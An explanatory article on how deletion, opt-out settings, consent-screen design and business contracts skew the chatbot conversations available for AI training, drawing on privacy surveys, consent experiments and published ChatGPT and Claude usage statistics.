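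Whether deletion keeps a chat out of training depends on timing. Suppose the tenant writes to the assistant on 1 March, and the developer copies that month's permitted chats into a training dataset on the 15th. Deleting the chat on the 10th keeps it out of the dataset, but by May a model may already have learned from it. The EDPB suggests several safeguards, including a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. The delay would protect users better, but it would also remove more conversations from the pool, which could skew the remaining data.

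Deletion can't undo training that has already finished. Training on the tenant's two drafts slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and later examples change the same parameters again, so the model contains no separate record of the boiler letter for the developer to erase. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection describes training data as "irrevocably incorporated" into models.

The developer could retrain the model from scratch without the deleted chat, but doing this for every request would take far too much computing power. Researchers are also working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular data's influence from a finished model. According to Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) in *Hoovered up as a data point*, companies hadn't widely adopted it for language models because its performance was questionable on models trained on vast datasets, and because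 the techniques relied on the assumption that private information comes in separate, easily removed pieces, which is rarely true of a conversation.

A developer can more easily stop a model from repeating something, for instance by blocking the landlord's name in its output. That solves some or all of the privacy problem, but the model keeps whatever it learned from the chat about writing letters. If the tenant's preference helped train a reward model, deleting the chat changes neither that reward model nor any assistant trained with it. The next reward model will exclude the preference only if the developer rebuilds its dataset.

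Many users overestimate what deletion does. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly, and almost half thought that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them, either immediately or within a few days. Just over a third believed the same about opting out of training. Users who think deletion works this way have little reason to delete a chat promptly, and may do it too late to keep the chat out of training.

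### Which conversations do people delete?

Deletion is fairly common. In the same survey, 31.3% of participants said they had deleted or cleared their chat history at some point, more than four times as many as said they had opted out of training. Recruitment for the survey didn't mention privacy, so it probably didn't attract unusually worried people, but more than 70% of participants had a degree. The figure also counts people rather than conversations, so someone who cleared their history once counts the same as someone who deletes every chat.

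People who regularly clear their whole chat history are largely absent from the data pool, much like people who have opted out, while those who delete only certain chats leave a partial record. The survey put both practices into one category, so it can't show which is more common.

Malki and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to share various kinds of information with a chatbot if the task called for it. The share who were not at all willing was 93.4% for banking details, 69.7% for personal photos, 47.9% for work content, 32.7% for personal life and relationships, and 20.9% for health and medical history. If people delete what they regret sharing, chats about work and money may disappear more often than chats about health. That is a guess, though, because refusing to share something is different from deleting it afterwards, and people who never enter their bank details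 have none to delete.

Business contracts already keep much professional material out of training, and users' reluctance to share work content may remove more. An accountant who uses a personal plan to check a client's figures might delete the chat out of duty to the client, but leave a chat about a holiday in place. The training data would then lose one of the few professional conversations that the contracts had not excluded.

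People may also delete chats for reasons other than secrecy. They might delete a conversation because the assistant was useless, and the developer would lose evidence of the failure, including the user's attempts to explain the problem. Or they might delete finished tasks and keep only the chats they plan to return to, so long, unfinished projects would be overrepresented. These habits would skew the data in different ways, and no published figures show which has the strongest effect.

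Some sensitive information never enters a chat. In the survey, 27% of participants said they had removed it from their prompts. Christakis argues that users who don't know how confidential a chat is may also hold back important details or avoid the most valuable uses. For example, a tenant who leaves out the child's asthma gets a weaker letter, but the developer may still record a thumbs-up. Unlike a deleted chat, this one stays in the training data, but it omits part of what the tenant needed because the tenant was unwilling to type it.

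## Who opts out, and does the wording of the choice matter?

No chatbot developer appears to publish the share of its users who refuse training. OpenAI explains on its help pages where to find the switch, but not how many people have used it. Anthropic can presumably work out its own figure. For a 2026 pilot project, it drew about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from consumers who had agreed to training and shared an analysis of them with the evaluation group METR, but its description of the sample doesn't include the share of users who had agreed. Anthropic could also compare the shares before and after September 2025, when it moved from opt-in to opt-out, according to Open Terms Archive. That comparison would be better evidence about chatbot defaults than any study of another product.

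The closest thing to a public opt-out rate comes from the British survey by Malki and colleagues, whose figures imply that fewer than 8% of participants had opted out of training. The survey had only 211 participants, so the figure could easily be off by three or four percentage points. Some people may also have believed they had opted out when they hadn't.

Even an exact opt-out rate wouldn't show how much data a developer loses, because some people use a chatbot more than others. If 7% of users opt out but write 20% of the conversations, the developer loses that 20%. If those users tried the product twice and left, it loses almost no data.

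So the evidence on who refuses has to come from other settings, mainly social media, advertising, medical records and websites. None of these is very close to a chatbot, but in some of them researchers could change the default at random and see who stayed, which no outsider can do with ChatGPT.

### What people charge for their Facebook data

In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) asked 5,028 American Facebook users how much money they would want to share their data with researchers and advertisers. They recruited 2,010 people through Facebook advertisements and 3,018 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The recruitment notices didn't reveal the topic, so people who worry about privacy had no special reason to stay away.

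Each participant put a price on five things: their profile page, their posts, their likes, their list of friends and followers, and their answers to the survey. For each, they first answered yes or no to a list of prices, then typed the lowest amount they would accept. A computer drew a random offer between $0 and $95. Each participant had a 2% chance of being selected to sell one of the five for real. If they had asked for no more than the offer, they sent in the data and received the full offer. This gave participants a reason to state their true minimum. Someone who would accept $40 but asks for $60 is paid the same $80 when the offer is $80, but misses a sale they would have accepted when the offer is $50.

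The researchers randomly varied two features of the screen. Some participants saw "yes" already selected at every price, which is an opt-out default. Others saw "no" already selected, and the rest had to choose for themselves. The listed prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100, although participants could type any amount afterwards.

In the version that *Marketing Science* published in 2025, participants wanted 22% less for their data under the opt-out default than under the opt-in default, and 37% less when they saw the lower list of prices. The default lowered the amount they asked for by about $5, and the price list lowered it by about $16. The number of extra people who share depends on how many have a price close to the company's offer, so a 22% lower price doesn't mean that 22% more people share.

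Participants' willingness to sell their data depended on what kind it was. They refused to sell at any price in 18.3% of their answers, but only 3.7% of them refused for all five kinds of data. Nearly a third wouldn't sell their list of friends, compared with 7% for their survey answers. A chatbot's training setting offers less choice, because one switch covers chats about recipes, tax returns and medical worries. Someone willing to share most of their chats has to allow training on all of them, opt out entirely, or remember to open a temporary chat for the ones they don't want to share.

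The participants who asked for the least money were on average younger, poorer and less educated than those who asked for more, and they clicked on more of Facebook's advertisements. Those who asked for more were also more likely to be women or Asian. A company that offered everyone the same deal would therefore tend to get too much data from the people who asked for the least, even if it didn't design the screen to influence their choice.

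### When more data makes a worse sample

Companies usually design consent screens to get as many people as possible to agree. Lin and Strulov-Shlain point out that this can make the data less representative. The participants in their study who valued their data least also responded most strongly to the screen's design, so a persuasive design adds more of the people who were already overrepresented.

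Suppose a product has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older users, and the developer can choose between three designs. The numbers are invented but follow the pattern the researchers describe.

| Design | Younger users who share | Older users who share | Total | Younger users as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 600 | 500 | 1,100 | 55% |
| Persuasive screen | 800 | 550 | 1,350 | 59% |
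| Default that nearly everyone keeps | 980 | 940 | 1,920 | 51% |

The persuasive screen brings in 250 more people than the neutral question, but 200 of them are young, so the sample moves further from the even age split among users. A team that looked only at the total would conclude that the persuasive screen worked better.

In simulations based on the experiment, the opt-out default combined with the low price list always collected the most data. The researchers compared it with the design that gave the most representative sample at the same price, based on characteristics such as age, income and education. In the median case, switching to the more representative design reduced bias by nearly 5% for every 1% of data the company gave up.

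The experiment doesn't strongly support the conclusion that opt-out defaults skew chatbot data. People with low valuations clearly tended to respond more strongly to the price list (a correlation of -0.46), but this tendency was almost absent for the default (-0.04), which seems to have moved nearly everyone by a similar amount. Chatbots have a default but, for consumers, no price. Other parts of a consent screen, such as a large "Accept" button or a pop-up that interrupts someone's work, might act more like the price list, but the researchers didn't test them.

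The third row of the table shows the opposite effect. When nearly everyone shares their data, no large group can be heavily over- or underrepresented. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that as the sample approached 100% of participants, the design that collected the most data tended to also be the least biased. They expect the conflict between collecting more data and reducing bias to be sharpest for new and small firms, which start with little data, whereas established firms may find that collecting as much as possible also reduces bias.

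When nearly all users share their data, no group can be heavily overrepresented, but a small group can still be missing entirely. If 95% of users share, a group's share of the data can be at most 100/95 times its share of the users, or about 5% more. Students who make up 20% of users would therefore make up only about 21% of the data, even if all of them shared. But if 2% of users are lawyers and only they refuse, the developer has data from 98% of its users and none from lawyers.

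If fewer than 8% of users opt out of chatbot training, the opt-out setting on personal plans probably has little effect on the overall mix of ages and incomes in the data, unless those who opt out are very heavy users. The setting matters more for small groups with a shared reason to use it, such as therapists or journalists. Business contracts could skew the data much more than the setting does, because they exclude nearly all of an organisation's conversations.

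The researchers also simulated showing different screens to different people. Splitting participants into just two groups by their characteristics raised the median reduction in bias, relative to the data lost, by 60%. A chatbot developer could likewise show a more persuasive screen to users who are underrepresented in its data. But this would put the most pressure on the people who are most reluctant to share their data, and a privacy regulator might not accept their consent as freely given.

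Lin and Strulov-Shlain describe their experiment as a proof of concept and don't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere. Their participants were selling data for cash, partly to advertisers, while chatbot users who allow training usually get nothing in return except perhaps a better product later. Facebook posts are also written for other people to read, unlike a chat about a lump or a debt. The general finding should carry over best, which is that the same screen can affect different groups differently and that counting how many people agree won't reveal this.

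The experiment also suggests that companies may get more refusals if they push too hard. Participants who saw the lower prices asked for less on average, but they also refused outright more often, in 21.2% of answers compared with 15.5%. Some may have found the offers insulting, or found it easier to refuse than to work out a price far above the ones on the screen.

### Who takes the trouble to refuse

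In online advertising, people rarely opt out when it takes some effort. In 2010 the American advertising industry introduced AdChoices, which let users opt out of advertising based on their browsing by clicking a small icon on an advertisement and going to a separate website. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, examined transactions on an exchange where companies buy and sell advertising space. Although people express strong privacy concerns in surveys, only 0.23% of the advertisements shown in the United States went to users who had opted out.

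Opting out of chatbot training is probably much more common than opting out through AdChoices. The switch is inside the product, and people have more obvious reasons to care about a conversation than about a record of which shoes they looked at. The percentages also measure different things, since the advertising figure is a share of advertisements and the British survey figure is a share of people. Still, AdChoices is a good reason not to estimate opt-outs from surveys that ask whether people are worried about privacy, because many people are worried and do nothing.

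The users who did opt out tended to be more technologically sophisticated, and opt-out rates were higher in older and wealthier cities. The city-level finding doesn't prove that older and wealthier residents opted out more, but it fits the Facebook results. The finding about technological sophistication may matter more for chatbots. If people with technical skills are the most likely to find the opt-out setting, developers lose data from some of the users who write the most demanding requests and are best able to notice subtle errors.

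Medical research provides a more direct comparison of opt-in and opt-out rules, because researchers often need patients' permission to reuse their records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies. In the 13 that used only an opt-in procedure, 84% of the people approached agreed, but rates in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%. In the one study that used only an opt-out procedure, 96.8% of patients stayed in.

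Only one study in the review tried both rules for the same purpose. Researchers in South Australia randomly assigned mothers to opt-in or opt-out consent for linking their children's vaccination records with their hospital records. Under opt-in, 120 of 564 mothers (21%) agreed, and the other 444 didn't reply. Under opt-out, 25 of 565 refused, so 95.6% stayed in. Because the two groups were similar, the results can be combined. About 4% of the mothers objected enough to write back, about 21% were willing enough to write back, and roughly three quarters would have done nothing in either case, so whether they were included depended on the rule.

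It also changed who was in the data. Under opt-in, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school at about sixteen, and mothers in the highest income group were about twice as likely as those in the lowest. Under opt-out, the researchers found no significant differences by age, education or income. They could hardly have detected any with only 25 refusals, but so few refusals also couldn't have skewed a group of 565 much.

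These results seem to contradict the Facebook experiment. Better-educated and richer people were more willing than others to share medical records, but they wanted more money for their Facebook data. One explanation is that the purpose matters, and people who distrust advertisers may be glad to help with vaccine safety. Another is that educated people are more likely to deal with forms and settings, which people use to agree under an opt-in rule and to refuse under an opt-out rule.

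Both explanations could be true, and together they suggest that the direction of the skew depends on the default. If a chatbot developer uses an opt-out rule, people who are protective of their data and people who are good at finding settings will both tend to opt out, and these are often the same people. Under an opt-in rule, the two tendencies would work against each other, because educated users who read the notice would be more likely to respond but might well refuse. This is an inference from two very different kinds of data, and nobody has tested it on a chatbot.

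Health and age also affect whose data is included. In a New Zealand breast cancer study that used an opt-in procedure, 13% of the patients who hadn't consented had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had. Among patients aged 80 or over, 26.5% hadn't consented, compared with 8.4% of those under 50. The records don't separate patients who declined from those who were never asked, and doctors may have been reluctant to bring up paperwork with very ill patients. Either way, the data underrepresented the most serious cases. A chatbot developer would have the same problem if it lost the chats of people in the worst trouble, whether because they opted out or because the subject was too painful to leave on record.

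Age is less consistently related to consent. The Australian mothers who opted in were older than those who didn't, but older patients were more likely to be missing in New Zealand and in a British study of anaemia. Several other studies found no difference. So higher refusal among older people in one setting is not a good reason to assume that chatbot data lacks them.

### How the question reaches people

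The studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed also differed in how patients were asked. 90.3% of patients agreed when they received the request as part of registering for care, 85.5% when someone asked them in person or by telephone, and 56.5% when the request came by post, although the rate was higher in the postal studies that sent reminders. The studies had different patients, so the method of asking may not explain all of the gap, but a letter is easier to ignore than a question at a reception desk.

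Anthropic's compulsory question about training is more like being asked at a hospital registration desk than ChatGPT's settings menu is. It probably produces more refusals than a hidden switch does, because some people who would never have opened the settings will say no when asked. The refusals may also be more balanced, since the question reaches people who aren't good at finding settings. But hospitals have an advantage over AI companies, because patients may trust them more and can see how the research might help someone like themselves.

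The details in a consent request can matter as much as its timing. In *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg showed 157 people descriptions of imaginary research projects that involved talking to a chatbot. The descriptions varied in seven ways, including how long the project would keep the data and whether it would train a model on it. People were less willing to take part when the data would be kept longer but, to the researchers' surprise, more willing when it would be used to train a model.

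People may be more willing to share data with a hypothetical university project than with a company, and nobody in the study had to share a real conversation. But the result suggests that some refusals have little to do with training. If Anthropic's five-year storage period puts some people off, letting them choose separately how long the company keeps their data might persuade them to allow training, and Anthropic could test this.

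### Being told about training changes behaviour

Consent notices can change both who stays in the data and how those people behave. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied photographers whose pictures became training data for commercial AI. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, they point out that people can limit access to what they have already made, change what they make next, or stop making anything. Chatbot users can similarly opt out, type different things, or go elsewhere.

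Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis tested the second possibility with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a small sum of money, and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore costs the second player money, and people do it mainly because they object to being treated unfairly.

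*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which some participants were told that their decisions would train an AI system. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Players who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to insist on a fair share, even when doing so cost them money. This change persisted after the training ended. These players seem to have been trying to teach the AI to be fair, so their decisions were a poor guide to how they would otherwise have played.

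In those experiments, the researchers told people directly about the training. Real products usually put that information behind a link, and *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested what happens then. The first of its two new experiments varied whether participants could choose to contribute to AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, while those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about any training.

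The second experiment compared a short explanation with a detailed one. Participants spent about as long reading each one, and their behaviour changed in similar ways. So a company can't expect to inform people better just by writing more, and a longer notice doesn't seem to distort the data more than a short one.

The researchers conclude that disclosure alters the data only when people engage with it. The first experiment alone can't establish this, because participants chose whether to read the disclosure. People who are curious about how an AI will use their decisions may also care more about fairness, and might have rejected more unfair offers anyway. The 2024 experiments make it more plausible that the information itself had an effect, because the researchers chose whom to tell. Whatever the cause, the resulting dataset mixes decisions from a minority who behave as if they are teaching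 the AI with decisions from a majority who do not.

Players in the ultimatum game have an obvious lesson to teach a model, but most chat users don't. A tenant who wants a letter about a boiler probably won't ask for a better one than they need just to improve the next model. The effect seems most likely in ratings, where users are already judging the response. For example, if an assistant praises a mediocre business plan, the plan's owner might enjoy the praise and press thumbs-up. But an owner who has read that ratings train future models might press thumbs-down, because they don't want those models to flatter everybody else.

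This wouldn't necessarily make the data worse, since a developer might prefer considered ratings from people who know what the ratings are for. But the developer couldn't treat ratings from people who had read the explanation as the same kind of evidence as ratings from people who hadn't, and it would need to record who had read it to tell them apart. If few people read the explanation, a stricter standard among them would have little effect on the average rating.

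### Opt-outs that nobody chose

All of this assumes that a recorded opt-out reflects somebody's decision. Website owners can also refuse AI training, and their refusals show how often that assumption fails. Most who refuse use robots.txt, a small file that lists which parts of a site automated crawlers may collect and, more recently, what they may use the content for.

For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) collected these signals from about 3.4 million working websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. On the main lists, 3.82% of Czech sites and 2.94% of Slovak sites refused AI training, compared with 0.70% of German ones. These figures alone don't show that Czechs and Slovaks are unusually worried about AI.

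Most of the difference comes from Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for other businesses. Shoptet writes its customers' robots.txt files, and its default settings allow search engines but refuse AI training. The refusal of AI training appeared in archived copies of its shops between August and September 2026. It accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones. Without it, the opt-out rates would be 0.84% and 0.88%, much closer to Germany's. Shop owners can change the setting, but many may not know it exists.

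Whether a website refuses AI training depends heavily on its platform's default setting. On platforms that refuse training unless the owner changes the setting, between 60% and 95% of sites refuse. Where owners have to switch the refusal on, at most 2.1% of sites do. The figure is 0.19% for sites built with Squarespace, a popular website builder. The platforms serve different kinds of customers, so the default may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that owners' own opinions have little effect on whether their sites refuse.

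Lawenda also found that the way researchers sample websites can hide refusals. The lists of websites came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training data. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler are mostly missing from the archive, and therefore from the lists. In a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains instead, 4.30% of working sites refused training, and platform defaults accounted for only 30% of the refusals. A study of chatbot users that relied on conversations available for training would have this problem in a more extreme form, because it would include no current refusals.

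Websites belong mostly to businesses and organisations, and a robots.txt file covers published pages, not private chats, so the percentages can't serve as estimates for ChatGPT or Claude. The problem of interpreting refusals applies more readily to chatbots, because other people also make this choice for their users. A parent may switch training off for a teenager, and Cursor turned on Privacy Mode by default for everyone in a team. If a developer found that users who had refused wrote more professional code than users who hadn't, the reason might be that more of them had team accounts, not that good programmers care more about privacy.

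Permission is just as hard to interpret. Lawenda notes that if a platform doesn't write a refusal, the sites on it stay open to AI crawlers without their owners deciding anything. A ChatGPT user who has never opened the settings menu has likewise given permission without deciding to.

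## Does the remaining data overrepresent casual and free-tier users?

The data available for training almost certainly overrepresents personal use relative to business use, because contracts exclude most organisations' conversations. The evidence that it overrepresents free accounts relative to paid personal ones is much weaker. Whether it overrepresents light users relative to heavy ones depends on whether one counts accounts, messages, tokens or ratings.

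Whether people use a chatbot casually is a separate question from whether they pay for it, though the two are often combined in one claim about "casual users". A freelance translator may work all day on a free account, and a Plus subscriber may ask only for recipes.

Whether casual and free-tier users are overrepresented also depends on what the pool is compared with. If two thirds of the messages in the pool are unrelated to work, the pool isn't skewed in that respect as long as the same is true of all messages sent to the product. The natural comparison is with all use of a developer's models, including use under business contracts.

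### What OpenAI's Signals data measures

Signals, a set of statistics from OpenAI's economic research team, is the best public source on what people type into ChatGPT. Version 3, released on 26 October 2026, covers July 2024 to September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), it includes only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans (Go is a low-priced subscription between Free and Plus). For each month, a language model sorts a million messages by topic and by whether they appear work-related, and no researcher reads them.

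Signals also leaves out people who have refused training. According to the version 3 notes quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, OpenAI excludes users who have opted out or deleted their accounts, along with Codex and all enterprise messages. Every account in the sample has a declared age of at least 18. For the first version, OpenAI also removed individual chats that users had deleted, according to its *Download data and methodology*. The passage Rijo quotes doesn't mention deleted chats, but OpenAI can't sample a chat it has already erased.

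So Signals roughly describes the ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI may train on, though this doesn't seem to have been its purpose. But OpenAI lists Codex among its sources of training data, so the training pool probably contains more code than Signals suggests. It probably also contains chats from teenagers, and from people who use ChatGPT without signing in and so presumably never declared an age.

Signals excludes people who opted out, so it can't show how they differ from other users. If every lawyer with a Plus account opted out tomorrow, next month's figures would include slightly fewer legal questions, but readers couldn't tell whether lawyers had opted out or were just asking less. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the same statistics for people who opted out. Its privacy policy seems broad enough to allow that, but some of those people might feel they had refused exactly this use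 of their data.

### What people on personal plans ask for

In September 2026, 32.2% of messages on personal ChatGPT plans related to work (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The largest topic was practical guidance, at 28.1%, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and technical help (programming, mathematics and data analysis) 4.6%.

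The mix was quite different in July 2024, when 51.6% of messages related to work, 34.1% to writing and 13.5% to technical topics. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) had already described a steady decline in work messages in the first version of the data, so the trend doesn't depend on version 3's larger sample.

The number of work messages sent to ChatGPT rose even as their share fell. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier paper by the economists behind Signals, and a post by one of its co-authors, *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, reports that work messages grew 3.4-fold in the year from June 2024, while non-work messages grew eightfold. A developer that draws training prompts at random will now get fewer work prompts per thousand, but one that searches for work prompts has more to choose from than before.

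OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that Codex is also drawing some technical work away from ordinary chats. When a freelancer moves from pasting functions into ChatGPT to running Codex on a personal plan, the code disappears from Signals but can stay in the trainable pool. Signals would show the same decline if an employee moved from a personal account to a company one, but that work normally leaves the pool too.

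Messages classed as non-work can still be demanding. According to the instructions OpenAI published, its classifier labels messages by whether they are likely to be part of someone's work or employment. The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The classifier sees up to ten earlier messages but isn't given the user's occupation. It would presumably label the tenant's letter about the boiler as non-work and the letting agent's reply as work, although the two letters need much the same skill. It may well label a doctoral student's request for help with a proof as non-work too.

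People ask ChatGPT for different things at work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people on personal plans are more than twice as likely to have it produce something or carry out a task when they use it for work as when they don't. Outside work, they mostly ask questions. A data pool with too few work messages will therefore tend to have too few drafts, edits and analyses, and too many explanations.

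Even the work messages that remain aren't representative of office work. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) finds that decisions are the largest category of Americans' work messages on personal plans, at 21.6%. Advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. These users seem to be thinking problems through with an assistant rather than handing it files to process, and business accounts contain much more work of the second kind.

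### How business use differs

OpenAI publishes separate statistics on organisations in *Enterprise signals*, which reports that Codex produced 64% of the text that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026, measured in output tokens. In a sample of more than 10 million messages, coding and "system or agent operations" made up nearly 75% of messages to agents, which are versions of the model that can use tools, edit files and carry out multi-step tasks.

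Much ordinary chat at work has a counterpart in the remaining data, at least by topic. Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT among enterprise customers, as it was on personal plans until early 2025. In a separate breakdown by department, OpenAI found that 60% of messages from IT and security departments are requests for how-to or procedural guidance, and practical guidance is also the biggest topic on personal plans. But a question about restoring a company's backups after an attack and one about hanging a shelf can both count as how-to guidance, so broad topics probably make the two populations look more alike than they are.

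The greater loss is in delegated work, and it is no longer mainly a loss of code. From February to June 2026, the number of enterprise employees using Codex each week grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, against fivefold in engineering. Growth that large must have started from a small base. Still, programmers with personal plans produce plenty of agent sessions that an AI developer is allowed to train on. A legal team that has an agent compare 200 supplier contracts almost certainly does so under its employer's account, and personal plans offer few substitutes for that kind of work.

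Anthropic's figures show a similar divide between its apps and its API. Its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, sorts uses into "augmentation" and "automation". In augmentation, the user learns, revises a task or gets feedback; in automation, the user hands the task over. In 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses of the API were automated, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai. People used the API more for coding and office administration, and Claude.ai more for education and writing.

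The gap is narrower in newer data, though it isn't clear by how much. Anthropic (2026) found that automation was still dominant in the API in November 2025. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that it had fallen sharply there by February 2026 and attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose only from 52% to 53%. The 77% figure is therefore probably too high for today, and the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

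| Traffic | May the developer train on it by default? | Main uses | Signs of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans (September 2026) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Practical guidance 28.1%, writing 21.4%, technical help 4.6% | People mostly ask questions outside work |
| ChatGPT and Codex, enterprise (June 2026) | No | Writing in chat; coding and agent operations in Codex and other agents | Codex produces 64% of output tokens |
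| Claude.ai (February 2026) | Yes on personal plans, unless the user opts out | Coding 35% | 53% augmentation |
| Claude API (2025) | No | More coding and office administration than Claude.ai | 77% automation |

The 35% figure for coding on Claude.ai comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, which also reports that coding is shifting to the API, where Claude Code accounts for a growing share. Anthropic may train on Claude Code sessions from personal accounts, so the index's split between app and API may not match which data the company can use.

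Claude's consumer traffic is also much less casual than ChatGPT's. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) moved to hourly data and grouped ordinary chats with Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), a Chinese news article about that report, puts personal use at about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. OpenAI and Anthropic use different classifiers, so 35% and ChatGPT's 67.8% aren't strictly comparable, but the classifiers alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Two developers with identical consent rules could end up with very different data pools because their products attract different people.

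According to the same article, people use Claude Code less for back-end architecture, API debugging and data storage at weekends, and more for agent design, automated trading and games. This fits the expectation, based on the rules at GitHub and Cursor, that code from personal accounts would lean towards hobby projects, at least for what people build in their own time. On weekdays, many of these people evidently do ordinary professional programming.

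Together, the contracts and the usage data strongly suggest that the pool overrepresents personal use. The size of the skew is harder to estimate because OpenAI reports on individuals and organisations separately, not as shares of one total. Business contracts keep many realistic prompts out of training, but they may exclude proportionately fewer user judgements, because automated traffic contains few user reactions. When a company's software sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight, for example, no user responds to the individual outputs.

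### Do free accounts crowd out paid ones?

Because free and paid personal plans share the same default, the consent rule alone doesn't raise free users' share of the data. If free accounts write 60% of the messages on personal plans and every plan loses the same fraction to opt-outs, free accounts still write 60% of what remains.

Paying users may refuse more often, since the advertising and Facebook studies suggest that wealthier and more technically skilled people guard their data more. But the difference in refusals would have to be very large to change the mix of data much. Suppose 60 of every 100 messages come from free accounts, and opt-outs remove 5% of free messages and 15% of paid ones. That leaves 57 free messages and 34 paid ones, so the free share rises only from 60% to about 63%, even though paid accounts lose messages at three times the rate.

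Business contracts can change the free share far more, without anyone changing a setting. In an invented example, suppose that of every 100 messages people send to ChatGPT, 42 come from free accounts, 28 from paid personal accounts and 30 from organisations. Once OpenAI excludes the organisations' messages, free accounts supply 42 of the remaining 70, or 60%, so they are heavily overrepresented compared with all traffic. Paid personal accounts are overrepresented too, because their share rises from 28% to 40%, and the ratio of free to paid personal messages stays the same.

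How large the free share really is takes some arithmetic. The first version of Signals gave the proportion of work messages within each plan, but not each plan's share of all messages. In September 2026, about three quarters of messages on the Free plan and 57.6% on Go had nothing to do with work, as Rijo reports. Since the overall figure of 67.8% is an average across the plans, weighted by how many messages each one contributes, it limits what the free share can be. If *f* is the free share and *p* is the proportion of non-work messages on all paid plans together, then:

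67.8 = 75*f* + *p*(1 − *f*)

Plus and Pro subscribers pay more than Go subscribers and probably use ChatGPT for work at least as often. If so, *p* is at most 57.6%. The table shows the results for that value and two lower ones.

| Non-work messages on paid plans | Free accounts' share of all messages | Free accounts' share of work messages |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 59% | 46% |
| 50% | 71% | 55% |
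| 40% | 79% | 62% |

These estimates are rough, and "about three quarters" alone could be off by several percentage points. They suggest that free accounts write most of the messages in this part of the pool, perhaps 60% to 80%. That share probably reflects who uses ChatGPT on personal plans more than who refused training.

In the last column, free accounts seem to supply about half of all work messages on personal plans. Only a quarter of free messages relate to work, but free users send so many messages that the total is large. Dropping free accounts to get a more professional pool would therefore discard a lot of professional material. Nor does payment reliably indicate professional use, since more than half of what Go subscribers type is unrelated to work.

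The discussion above applies to chatbots that give free and paying users the same default. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API excluded paying customers' traffic from training, so the rule itself skewed the remaining data toward free users.

### Light and heavy users

The balance between light and heavy users depends first on whether we count accounts, messages or tokens. Suppose 100 light users send 10 messages a week each and five heavy users send 400 each. Light users hold 95% of the accounts but write only a third of the messages (1,000 out of 3,000). If heavy users also ask for longer work, so that replies to them average 1,500 tokens and replies to light users average 300, light users account for 9% of the text the model produces.

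Now suppose three of the five heavy users work for companies with business plans, and the developer can't train on their conversations. The last column of the table shows how the light users' share changes. All the numbers are invented, including the rates at which people give ratings.

| What is counted in a week | Light users | Heavy users | Light share of everything | Light share without the three business users |
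|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 5 | 95% | 98% |
| Messages | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 56% |
| Tokens in replies | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 9% | 20% |
| Ratings, if everyone rates 1 message in 100 | 10 | 20 | 33% | 56% |
| Ratings, if light users rate 1 in 50 and heavy users 1 in 500 | 20 | 4 | 83% | 93% |

Removing three people out of 105 hardly changes the number of accounts, but it raises light users' share of the messages from under half to over half. The effect depends on heavy users being more likely than light ones to have business accounts. That seems plausible for people who use agents all day, though Signals and Enterprise Signals don't compare the two groups directly.

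Use varies widely between organisations. In June 2026, firms in the top tenth of OpenAI's enterprise customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as firms in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI ranks the firms by this same measure, so the top tenth is bound to come out ahead, but that doesn't explain why the gap more than tripled in five months. The heaviest users probably work at these firms, and developers can't normally learn from their conversations.

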